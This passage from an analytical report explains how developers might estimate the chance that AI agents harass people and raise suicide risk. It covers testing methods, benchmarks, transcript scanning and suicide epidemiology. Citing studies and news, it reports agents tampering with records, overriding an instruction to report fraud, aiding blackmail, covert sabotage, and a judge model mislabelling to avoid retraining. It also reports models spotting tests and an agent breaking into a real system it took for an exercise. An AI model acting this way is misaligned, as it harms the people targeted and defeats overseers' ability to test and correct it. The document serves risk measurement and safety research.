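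None of the cases described here led to a known suicide attempt, but this is weak evidence that agent harassment is safe. Suppose there had been ten real targets, each with the 0.6% annual risk of an attempt found in the German survey, and that harassment doubled this risk. We would expect only 0.06 extra attempts over a year, with a 94% chance of no extra attempts. If an attempt followed, the family and doctors might never learn that the messages had come from an agent.

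## Measuring how often an agent would harass someone

Outsiders know of too few cases to calculate h, but a developer can run an agent many times before release and read its logs after release. Tests usually give the probability of harassment per run, where a run is one attempt at a task. To get h, the developer multiplies this probability by the number of tasks an agent does in a year and by the average number of people it harasses per incident. For example, an agent that does 2,000 tasks a year and harasses one person in every million tasks has an h of 0.002.

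For agents that do 2,000 tasks a year, the recorded cases are consistent with rates from one target per 34,000 tasks to one per 434 million. A test with a few hundred runs would probably find no harassment at either rate.

### Simulated situations

A developer can put an agent in an invented situation and see whether it harasses someone. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used this method in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) to study other misconduct, such as sabotage and helping with fraud. They wrote the scenarios, and an automated auditor ran each one 20 times for each model tested. The auditor is an AI model that plays the user and simulates the agent's surroundings. Another model, the judge, read the transcripts and sorted them by outcome.

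In one scenario, a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment from investors. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. The researchers calculated a Wilson 95% interval for each rate, a range of plausible true rates that works even when the count is zero. It was about 43% to 82% for GPT-5.5 and 0% to 16% for Sonnet 4.6. Twenty runs can show that a model does something repeatedly, but Lynch and colleagues caution that 20 is too few to rank models.

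These percentages also aren't deployment rates, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted the details to the models they were testing. If a developer tries 200 scenarios and finds one in which the agent harasses somebody half the time, the 50% applies only to that scenario. To estimate h, the developer would need to know how often deployed agents end up in similar situations. A model with a low rate may also fail more often in a different version of the scenario.

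None of the main case studies is about harassment, but a few runs involve similar behavior. In some runs of the founder scenario, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop, after the founder had told it to take no further action. The accusation was correct, but an agent that misread the records could accuse an innocent person in the same way. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

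To test for unprompted attacks, a developer could write a scenario similar to the matplotlib case. The agent would get an ordinary coding task, a simulated blog and a simulated email account, and somebody would politely reject its work. The developer could vary how final the rejection is, how much that person has posted about themselves, and whether the operator answers the agent's questions.

The judge needs testing too. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that the correct label would be used to train this behaviour away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. This fell to 16.7% when it was told that the wrong label would be used that way. A stricter definition reduced the errors to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in about three quarters of calls. A judge might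 similarly fail to label an agent's conduct as harassment when the agent exposes someone who seems to deserve it. It would be sensible to leave the consequences of the labels out of the judge's prompt and have people check a sample of them.

### Harassment benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers can run on many models. Gray Swan's *AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark for the misuse of agents, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including harassment. *AgentHarm* reported that leading models were surprisingly compliant, even when nobody tried to get around their safety training. Those models are now more than two years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

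*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer exchanges. One agent played a harasser with a stated goal, another played the victim, and a judge looked for abuse in each of the harasser's messages. Without further manipulation, the attack succeeded 63.8% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 39.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. After the researchers trained the models further on abusive conversations, the rates rose to about 96% for Llama and 95–99% for Gemini. Both models were small or already dated at the time, so the rates for current models could be very different.

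Most of the abuse was insults and hostile language. Llama without the extra training produced insults in about half of the tests but threats or blackmail in fewer than 4%. In some conditions, Llama's insults fell from 41% of first messages to 13% of fifth messages, while Gemini's rose from 48% to 73%, so a test that stopped after one message would have made the two models look much more alike than they were.

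*Helpful to a Fault* makes a related criticism, that older benchmarks for agents mostly give the agent a single instruction. Its method spreads a harmful plan over several instructions and adapts them to the agent's replies. An agent that refuses a direct request to harass someone might still find their address in one step and write a hostile message in another.

All these benchmarks start with somebody who wants to do harm. They can help estimate how often an agent complies with such a person, but not how many such people there are or how often agents attack without being told to.

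### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real conversations to avoid the problem of choosing scenarios. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real replies to see how accurate the forecast was.

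One of the 20 categories was harassment, meaning abusive, hostile or threatening content about a person or group, other than hate speech. The last column below gives results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports these results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

| Model | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate per 100,000 replies | Failures on challenging prompts |
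|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 32.0 | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 21.0% |

For GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging prompts was about 330 times the rate in real use. A developer who used the challenging-prompt rate of 21% in the formula as the chance of harassment per task would get a far too high estimate of the risk. But results on the challenging prompts correctly predicted whether harassment would rise or fall with each new model, while the simulation was wrong about one of the three changes.

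All three forecasts were too low, by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. Because the errors were so similar, a developer could try multiplying the next forecast by about 1.8. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across all categories were off by a median factor of 1.5, and occasionally by a factor of around ten. It also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

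The rate of 63.4 per 100,000, or about 1 in 1,600, counts text in a chat window, much of which may never have reached the person it was about. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, and the interface that outside developers use to build agents. The rate is therefore weak evidence about agents with their own email accounts. The sample may also have missed people who used temporary chats because they planned to harass someone.

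Williams and colleagues also tried the method on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. An unreleased model using real tools could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original run, the code and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Similar simulations of email and blogs could test for harassment without sending messages to real people.

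### When a test finds nothing

Suppose an agent has a probability p of harassing someone in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harassment in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no incidents.

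With no incidents in 3,000 runs, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million runs would produce 10,000 incidents. The high end of the range from the recorded cases is one target per 34,000 tasks. A developer would need about 102,000 runs without an incident to rule out that rate, and 1.3 billion to rule out the low end. A single incident raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs.

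The upper limit is higher if the judge misses some harassment. For example, it rises from 3/n to 4/n if the judge catches only three quarters of cases. The runs may also be less independent than they look. Suppose a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario largely determines what the agent does, the test is closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the upper limit is about 10%.

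### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it classified at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations, although a model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one.

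A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful because it expects someone to read the transcript, or less careful because it believes nobody real is involved. In a cybersecurity exercise in January 2026, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in 87% of its reasoning, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. An agent might similarly write abusive messages to a real person because it believes the person is part of a test.

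One partial solution is to separate the runs in which the model mentions being tested from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in 12 of 20 runs of a sabotage scenario by Lynch and colleagues. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. If a model mentions a test in 2,400 of 3,000 runs and harasses nobody, only the other 600 are good evidence about real use, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Even 0.5% may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

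### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

A test can provide more information if the developer measures how close the agent came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a bad output, even when no bad output appeared. They then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

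The researchers convert each probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and minimums, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above s should fall in a straight line as s rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing harassment, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The developer could then predict, without having seen any harassment, that the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

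Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about five percentage points for the worst prompt. They did not test harassment or long tasks.

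To use the method for harassment, a developer would replace each prompt with a complete situation and run the agent in it many times. This could be very expensive, since measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly takes tens of thousands of runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the original prompt. The technique alters a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each output. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular output, that output counts as a thousandth of a case.

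Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 7 million chance of giving a harmful answer. Another model reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to evade any safeguards, and the worst version had about a 1 in 700 chance of getting one. Testing only the original wording would have underestimated the chance for the worst version by a factor of 10,000.

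This method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so a company that builds agents on somebody else's model may be unable to use it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations on them, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth each round, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers, which are easy to score by degree. Harassment is harder to score by degree, because an agent can go from polite messages to publishing an accusation in one step. The prompts were also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues say their results are not estimates of how often the behaviour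 occurs in deployment.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues can fail for several reasons. They depend on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can distort the line. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, and that assumption would fail if the developer gave the agent a blog after the test. Finally, the researchers checked forecasts only for sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. A developer with 1,000 test situations and a billion tasks a year would need a forecast for a set a million times larger.

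### Scanning real transcripts

After release, a developer can search the agent's transcripts with a classifier, a program that flags likely harassment. Suppose there are 10 million runs and 100 contain harassment. If the classifier catches 90% of the harassment and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs, it will flag 90 runs that contain harassment and about 10,000 that don't. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that contain harassment, is therefore only about 0.9%.

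A second, more careful check could remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones will remain, few enough for people to read. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes. Two classifiers built on the same model might both mistake a novelist's villain for a real harasser.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the number of flags, instead of having people review the flagged runs, does not work well when harassment is rare. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.11% of harmless runs instead of the expected 0.1%, there will be 1,000 extra false alarms, and the developer would estimate about 1,200 cases of harassment instead of 100.

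Missed cases are even harder to count. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find no harassment, there could still be up to 10,000 missed cases among 10 million runs, by the rule of three. A better way to measure misses is to insert invented examples of harassment and count how many the classifier flags, as long as the examples resemble what agents really do.

A scan can also miss transcripts that are not in the set it searches. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by its models after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan had missed a separate batch. The company found that batch, which contained the break-in from January, while preparing material for outside investigators. A developer should therefore check the number of transcripts against an independent count of runs.

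Privacy limits who can do this work, because companies usually cannot share users' conversations with outside researchers, as OpenAI points out. Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent private ones. This raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate. But WildChat contains users' chats with a chatbot, so it cannot replace the logs of agents that write to strangers.

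Developers who release a model's weights normally see no transcripts from people who run it on their own computers. When an operator switches between providers, as in the matplotlib case, one model might collect facts about a person and another might write the article, with nothing obviously wrong in the first company's logs. A rate estimated from scanned transcripts should therefore apply only to the agent-years the developer can see, with a separate and much wider range for the rest.

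### Deliberate misuse

For ordered harassment, h depends on how many operators want to hurt someone and how hard they try. The developer can estimate it by multiplying the share of agents with such an operator, the number of people each of these operators tries to harass in a year, and the chance that the agent eventually complies, which is the only one of the three that testing helps estimate.

People who want to harass someone can try again after a refusal. If an agent complies with 5% of requests and its operator tries 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Suppose 1 in 1,000 agents has an operator who tries to harass two people a year. Then h is 0.001 × 2 × 0.64, or about 0.0013. Safety training that reduced compliance from 5% to 1% would lower h by a factor of only about 3.5, because the operator still gets 20 attempts.

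This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which may make the estimate too high if some requests never work, or too low if the operator learns from each refusal. Persistence can matter a lot. In Angell and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The number of motivated operators is probably the most uncertain part of the estimate. Refused requests in a developer's logs give a rough minimum, since they come from some of the people who tried. But people who expect a refusal may go straight to another company's model, and the number could rise quickly if a news story shows others what agents can do. A developer should try several values for this number and should not use the rule of three, because people who want to cause harm will look for situations the tests left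 out.

A developer who releases a model's weights should also assume that some operators will remove its safeguards, for example with the kind of further training Padhi and colleagues tested. For those operators, a chance of compliance close to 100% seems reasonable, however often the original model refuses.

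## Who is reached and how high their risk already is

The formula also depends on whom an agent harasses. A developer divides the targets into a few groups, then estimates each group's share of the targets, w, and its baseline risk, b. The easiest starting point is the general population, because surveys and death records give its baseline directly. The developer can then adjust for how targets differ from that population.

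### Yearly rates in the general population

The main US source on suicidal thoughts and attempts is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025. SAMHSA (2026), the government agency that runs it, reports the share of people who had serious thoughts of suicide, made a plan or attempted suicide in the past year. Particle.news' *U.S. Suicide Deaths Dipped in 2024, CDC Reports* gives a preliminary count of about 48,800 suicide deaths in 2024, or 13.7 per 100,000 people of all ages. Nearly all of those who died were adults, so the rate among adults is about 18 per 100,000.

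| Outcome in a year | US adults | US adolescents aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Suicide plan | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| Suicide attempt | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Death by suicide | about 0.018% | about 0.007% |

The adolescent death rate uses older data and covers a wider age range. It is based on a count of about 3,000 deaths among Americans aged 10 to 19 in 2018, which Peprah, Oduro and colleagues (2023) cite in *Cyberbullying victimization and suicidal ideation among in-school adolescents in three countries*.

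For every adult who died by suicide, about 47 attempted it and 285 seriously considered it. Adolescents are three times as likely as adults to report an attempt but less than half as likely to die by suicide. A developer who divided adolescent attempts by 47 to estimate deaths would get a figure about nine times too high.

The adolescent attempt rate also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In CDC's 2023 Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which high school students fill in at school, 20.4% reported seriously considering suicide in the past year and 9.5% reported attempting it. Both figures fell in 2025, according to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026). The 2023 attempt rate is more than three times SAMHSA's 2.9%, but SAMHSA's survey includes younger children and reaches adolescents at home, where a parent may be nearby. Neither survey is clearly right, so a developer whose agents might target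 teenagers should run the estimate with both rates.

Rates outside the United States are similar enough that the choice of country matters less. The attempt rate in the German survey was 0.6%. Euronews' *Día Mundial para la Prevención del Suicidio* (2026) puts suicide deaths in the European Union at nearly 50,000 a year, or about 11 per 100,000 people. Scoop's *‘Shift The Narrative’ On Suicide To Prevent Loss Of 720,000 Lives Annually* (2025) puts the worldwide suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021. In October 2026, the World Health Organization published estimates up to 2023, so a newer figure may be available. Among the mostly Argentine students in the study by Peprah and colleagues, 21.1% had seriously considered attempting suicide in the past 12 months, close to the figure in the US school survey.

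Two other published figures could be mistaken for yearly attempt rates. Grimland, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberbullying Victimization and Suicide Attempt Among Adolescents*, found that 4.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds in six countries had ever attempted suicide. ASHE's *CDC finds ED visits for suspected suicide attempts highest among adolescents* gives a rate of 82.2 per 10,000 emergency department visits, or 0.82%, for ages 12 to 17. That is almost the same as the yearly attempt rate for adults, but it does not directly measure the share of people who attempt suicide.

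### Where the risk is concentrated

Most people included in these averages have a very low risk, but a few have a risk many times higher. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) combined studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. Within a year, about 16% had returned to hospital after harming themselves again, and 1.6% had died by suicide, roughly 90 times the yearly rate among US adults.

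Suicide risk is also high in the months after a stay in a psychiatric hospital. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung et al., 2017) found 484 suicides per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). In the first three months after discharge, the rate was 1,132. Using that figure as the risk for a whole year would overstate it, because the rate falls later. About 0.28% of patients died by suicide in those three months.

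An earlier suicide attempt is linked to higher risk even when it is not recent. Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies for *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* and found that people who had attempted suicide before had about 3.4 times the odds of a later attempt.

Loneliness is much more common than a hospital stay. In the survey that Peprah and colleagues analysed, 7% of students who never felt lonely had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 66% of those who always felt lonely. Students who felt lonely most of the time or always made up 17% of the sample but 44% of those with suicidal thoughts. The survey cannot show whether loneliness led to the thoughts or the reverse, but a baseline only has to measure how common the outcome is in the group. Suicide attempts may be more or less concentrated among lonely students than suicidal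 thoughts are.

A developer who adds a high-risk group to the estimate has to lower the baseline for everyone else to avoid counting the same attempts twice. Suppose 0.5% of adults went to hospital after self-harm in the past year (an invented share) and 16% of them will attempt suicide in the next. This group contributes 0.08 percentage points of the national attempt rate of 0.9%, so the baseline for the other 99.5% is about 0.82%.

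If agents chose targets at random, the average baseline would still be 0.9%. If the high-risk group made up 5% of targets, the average would be 0.95 × 0.82% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 1.6%, and the estimate would nearly double.

Focusing on one such group would miss most attempts. In the same example, people who recently went to hospital have by far the highest risk, but they account for only about 9% of attempts in the general population. The other 91% come from people with a much lower risk, because there are so many more of them.

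### Why targets are not a random sample

No survey covers people harassed by agents, so the best evidence is about people harassed by other people. In the Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment* (2021), 41% of US adults said that someone had harassed them online at some point. The share was 64% among adults under 30 and about seven in ten among lesbian, gay and bisexual adults. Younger people attempt suicide more often, so the baseline rate of attempts is higher among harassed people than among adults overall.

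The pattern among LGBTQ+ students is similar. CDC found that in 2023 about three in ten had been bullied at school. Two in ten had attempted suicide, about twice the rate among all students. The bullying may have contributed to some of these attempts, but they still belong in the baseline because students already bullied by classmates carry that risk before any agent gets involved.

People who harass others without using AI often pick someone they know and can see is struggling. Nobody picks the target this way when an AI agent attacks someone unprompted or makes a careless accusation. The existing surveys are therefore a better guide to harassment that a person orders an agent to carry out than to these cases. The effects below are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

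| Possible target | How an agent comes to target them | Likely effect on the baseline for attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainers | They reject the agent's work | Lower, since most are adults well enough to run a project |
| Moderators | They delete its posts or suspend its account | Unclear, since many already receive abuse |
| Journalists | They write about its operator | Slightly lower, since most are adults in work |
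| Teachers | A parent or student has a grievance | Slightly lower, for the same reason |
| People in police, court or debt records | The agent finds their names during research | Higher, since legal and money troubles add to risk |
| Former partners and classmates | The operator names them | Higher, since many are young or have suffered earlier abuse |

Many open-source maintainers are men, and men have a higher suicide death rate than women, so the effect on deaths can be the opposite of the effect on attempts. A developer who lowers the attempt baseline for maintainers should therefore keep the death baseline unchanged or raise it.

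Age makes a moderate difference. If 10% of targets are adolescents, the average baseline rises from 0.9% to 1.1% with SAMHSA's rates, or to about 1.8% with the school survey's rate of 9.5%.

Agents can more easily find people who post about their troubles, which raises the baseline risk among the people they reach. Isolated people with no online presence are harder to reach, which lowers it. The US survey leaves out people in hospitals and prisons, as SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* explains. Its figures therefore miss some of the people at highest risk, but agents will seldom contact them because they are also harder to reach.

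The average baseline rate of suicide attempts is perhaps 0.5% to 1% a year among targets of unprompted attacks, who are mostly working adults, and 1% to 3% among targets of ordered harassment. The rate for targets of careless accusations could fall in either range, depending on whether the agent was reading software forums or arrest records.

### Why a developer cannot pick out the vulnerable

Although risk is concentrated in some groups, a developer can't rely on an agent to identify vulnerable people and leave only them alone. A group can have a high average risk even though nobody can tell which of its members will attempt suicide. Franklin and colleagues found that no kind of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years.

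Most of the studies they reviewed tested one factor at a time. Statistical models that combine many factors do better at ranking people by risk, but rare outcomes cause them the same trouble with false alarms as a classifier that scans transcripts. The equivalent of the classifier's precision is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high-risk who go on to have the outcome:

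PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag.

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 100,000 adults. At a baseline of 0.9%, 900 of them will attempt suicide in the next year. The model flags 720 of them and misses 180. It also flags 9,910 people who will not make an attempt, so its positive predictive value is 720 / 10,630, or 6.8%.

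The result for deaths is far worse. About 18 of the 100,000 will die by suicide. The model flags about 14 of them along with almost 10,000 others, so only about one in 700 flagged people dies by suicide. Even with a specificity of 99%, only about one in 70 would.

Published suicide prediction models have the same weakness. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 of them in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*. Most had good overall accuracy, but for most, no more than 1% of the people they flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

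Results since then are somewhat better. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that about 6% of the people flagged as high-risk later died by suicide. Part of the improvement may come from studying patients whose risk was already high, since the share of flagged people who die by suicide rises with the baseline risk. The models still missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after self-harm.

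Doctors can sometimes use a model that raises many false alarms, because an extra phone call to a patient takes little effort and may help. An agent could likewise be gentler with anyone it flags. The larger danger is to the people it doesn't flag, if the developer treats them as safe to attack.

These models also used medical records, whereas an agent usually has only a few web pages. Even medical records would not be enough, because about half of the 54.6 million US adults with a mental illness received no mental health treatment in the past year, according to SAMHSA. Asking people directly also has limits. A review cited in Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* found that about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death.

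Some psychiatrists want to replace questions about intent with an assessment for what they call suicide crisis syndrome, a state in which a person feels trapped and frantically hopeless, cannot control their thoughts and withdraws from others. At least one US hospital system has begun screening psychiatric patients for it. This approach may work better, but it requires a clinician to assess the person, and no developer can arrange that for strangers its agents write about.

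Screening would also create a new danger, because a malicious operator could find targets with a tool that guesses which strangers are suicidal. It is safer to assume that any target might be vulnerable and to use protections that cover everyone.

### Is suicide too poorly understood to blame on technology?

Techdirt, a technology blog, argues that the failure to predict suicides is a reason to doubt that technology causes them. It notes that people blamed cyberbullying, then social media, and now AI chatbots. If psychiatrists cannot foresee the death of a patient they have treated for a year, it argues, a lawyer or journalist can hardly know that someone who died would have lived without the chatbot. Techdirt accepts that AI can make things worse for somebody already in crisis, but it says the living blame technology mainly to have a tangible enemy, and warns that this draws attention away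 from poor mental health care.

The argument is strong when applied to a single death, since no investigation can rerun the year without the attack.

Suicides are much easier to predict for a population than for individuals. Nobody could have listed in advance the people who would die by suicide in the United States in 2025, but the 2024 total would have been a very good estimate of how many would. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that deaths rose by nearly 250, or about 0.5%. Even if the risk had stayed the same and the deaths were independent, chance alone would typically change the total by about 300 from one year to the next.

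The same reasoning applies to causes. Doctors usually cannot say whether smoking caused a particular person's heart attack, but they know smoking causes heart attacks because smokers have more of them than similar nonsmokers. Researchers can study the effects of harassment in the same way, by comparing harassed people with similar people who were not harassed, without explaining any individual case.

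The stable totals support the baseline, b, but don't show that harassment raises the risk, and Techdirt is right to ask for evidence that it does. Existing differences between the two groups can also explain much of an apparent effect. When Peprah and colleagues adjusted for loneliness, drug use, parental support and other factors, the odds ratio linking cyberbullying to suicidal thoughts fell from 3.13 to 1.88. Some of that drop may be overcorrection, since bullying can make a student lonely.

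## How much harassment raises the risk of suicidal behaviour

The relative risk in the formula also has to come from studies of people harassing each other. Most of these studies cover teenagers bullied online by classmates, and a few cover adults bullied at work. A software maintainer attacked by a stranger's agent is in a different position from either group, but no closer comparison exists.

### Surveys of young people

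*Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People* (John, Glendenning and colleagues, 2018) is a review of 26 independent studies with 156,384 participants under 25. Young people who had experienced cyberbullying had 2.57 times the odds of a suicide attempt (95% interval 1.69 to 3.90) and 2.15 times the odds of suicidal thoughts (1.70 to 2.71). At SAMHSA's yearly attempt rate of 2.9% for adolescents, an odds ratio of 2.57 corresponds to a relative risk of about 2.5.

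Reviews of bullying in general, online or not, give similar results. *Risk and Protective Factors of Self-harm and Suicidality in Adolescents*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports pooled odds ratios of 2.23 and 2.34 for suicidal thoughts. *The association between bullying victimization and suicidal ideation among students in Africa*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found a weaker association, at 1.68 (1.56 to 1.81). Chance is very unlikely to explain an association found across so many participants and countries.

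It is much less clear whether the bullying causes the suicidal behaviour. Of the 33 articles that John and colleagues reviewed, 28 used surveys that asked about bullying and suicidal behaviour at the same time. Participants usually answered yes or no to a single question about bullying, so the results combine people who got a few nasty messages with people who suffered months of abuse. None of the studies measured deaths by suicide.

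### How much of the association is confounding

Some of the association may come from confounders, such as a violent home, that raise both the chance of harassment and the risk of suicide. Arnon, Brunstein Klomek and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Association of Cyberbullying Experiences and Perpetration With Suicidality in Early Adolescence*, a study of 10,414 American children aged 10 to 13. Of the children who had been targets of cyberbullying but not perpetrators, 22.4% reported suicidal thoughts or an attempt at some point, compared with 6.1% of those who had been neither. The table shows how the odds ratio fell as the researchers adjusted for more factors. The last column also adjusts for offline bullying and other offline aggression between the children.

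| Factors adjusted for | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, also adjusted for offline aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, ethnicity and parents' education | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| The above, plus family conflict, parental supervision, school environment, stressful events and discrimination | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| The above, plus other psychological symptoms | 1.8 | 1.7 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, so the drop from 4.2 to 1.7 removes more than three quarters of the excess odds. A developer who used an estimate adjusted only for demographics could easily overstate the harm several-fold.

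Even an odds ratio of 1.7 may be too high. Arnon and colleagues point out that the ratio fell each time they adjusted for more factors, which suggests that adjusting for factors they did not measure would lower it further. A short questionnaire also measures factors such as family conflict only roughly, so adjusting for them does not remove all of their influence.

On the other hand, 1.7 may be too low, because bullying can cause psychological symptoms. Suppose harassment led to suicide attempts only by making people depressed. If researchers compared harassed and unharassed people who were equally depressed, they would find no difference in attempts, even though stopping the harassment would prevent some attempts.

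Sampasa-Kanyinga, Roumeliotis and Xu (2014) analysed a survey of 2,999 Canadian students in *Associations between Cyberbullying and School Bullying Victimization and Suicidal Ideation*. They found an odds ratio of 2.35 for suicidal thoughts among cyberbullied students, after adjusting for demographics, substance use and screen time. Also adjusting for depression lowered it to 1.44 (0.84 to 2.45). They interpret the drop as evidence that cyberbullying leads to suicidal thoughts through depression. But the questions about bullying and depression covered the same 12 months, so the students may equally have been depressed before the bullying began. The better estimate of the bullying's effect is 2.35 if the bullying came first and 1.44 if the depression did.

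### Which came first

Studies that follow people over time can help show whether bullying or suicidal thoughts came first. In *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents*, Nagata, Shim and colleagues (2025) asked 9,799 American children about cyberbullying when most were 11 or 12, and about suicidal thoughts and behaviour a year later. Those who had been cyberbullied had 2.62 times the odds (1.73 to 3.98) of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour, after adjustment for demographics and for any such thoughts or behaviour at the start. The whole association is therefore unlikely to come from suicidal children attracting more bullying.

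However, this analysis did not adjust for family conflict or offline bullying, and adjusting for them made a large difference in the study by Arnon and colleagues. Both teams also used data from the same group of children, so their results are not independent.

Two other findings from the cohort suggest that confounding remains. Children who had bullied others online had 3.48 times the odds of later suicidal thoughts or behaviour (1.30 to 9.31), though many of them had also been targets. Cyberbullying also predicted trying cannabis (odds ratio 4.65). Some children may turn to drugs because of bullying, but a lack of supervision at home could lead to both.

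An Indian study found almost no lasting association between online or phone harassment and suicidal thoughts. For *The effects of cyberbullying victimization on depression and suicidal ideation among adolescents*, Maurya, Muhammad and colleagues (2022) interviewed about 16,000 young people twice, three years apart. Those who reported harassment at the second interview had 2.50 times the odds of having seriously considered suicide in the past year. For harassment reported at the first interview, the odds ratio was 1.08 (0.83 to 1.40).

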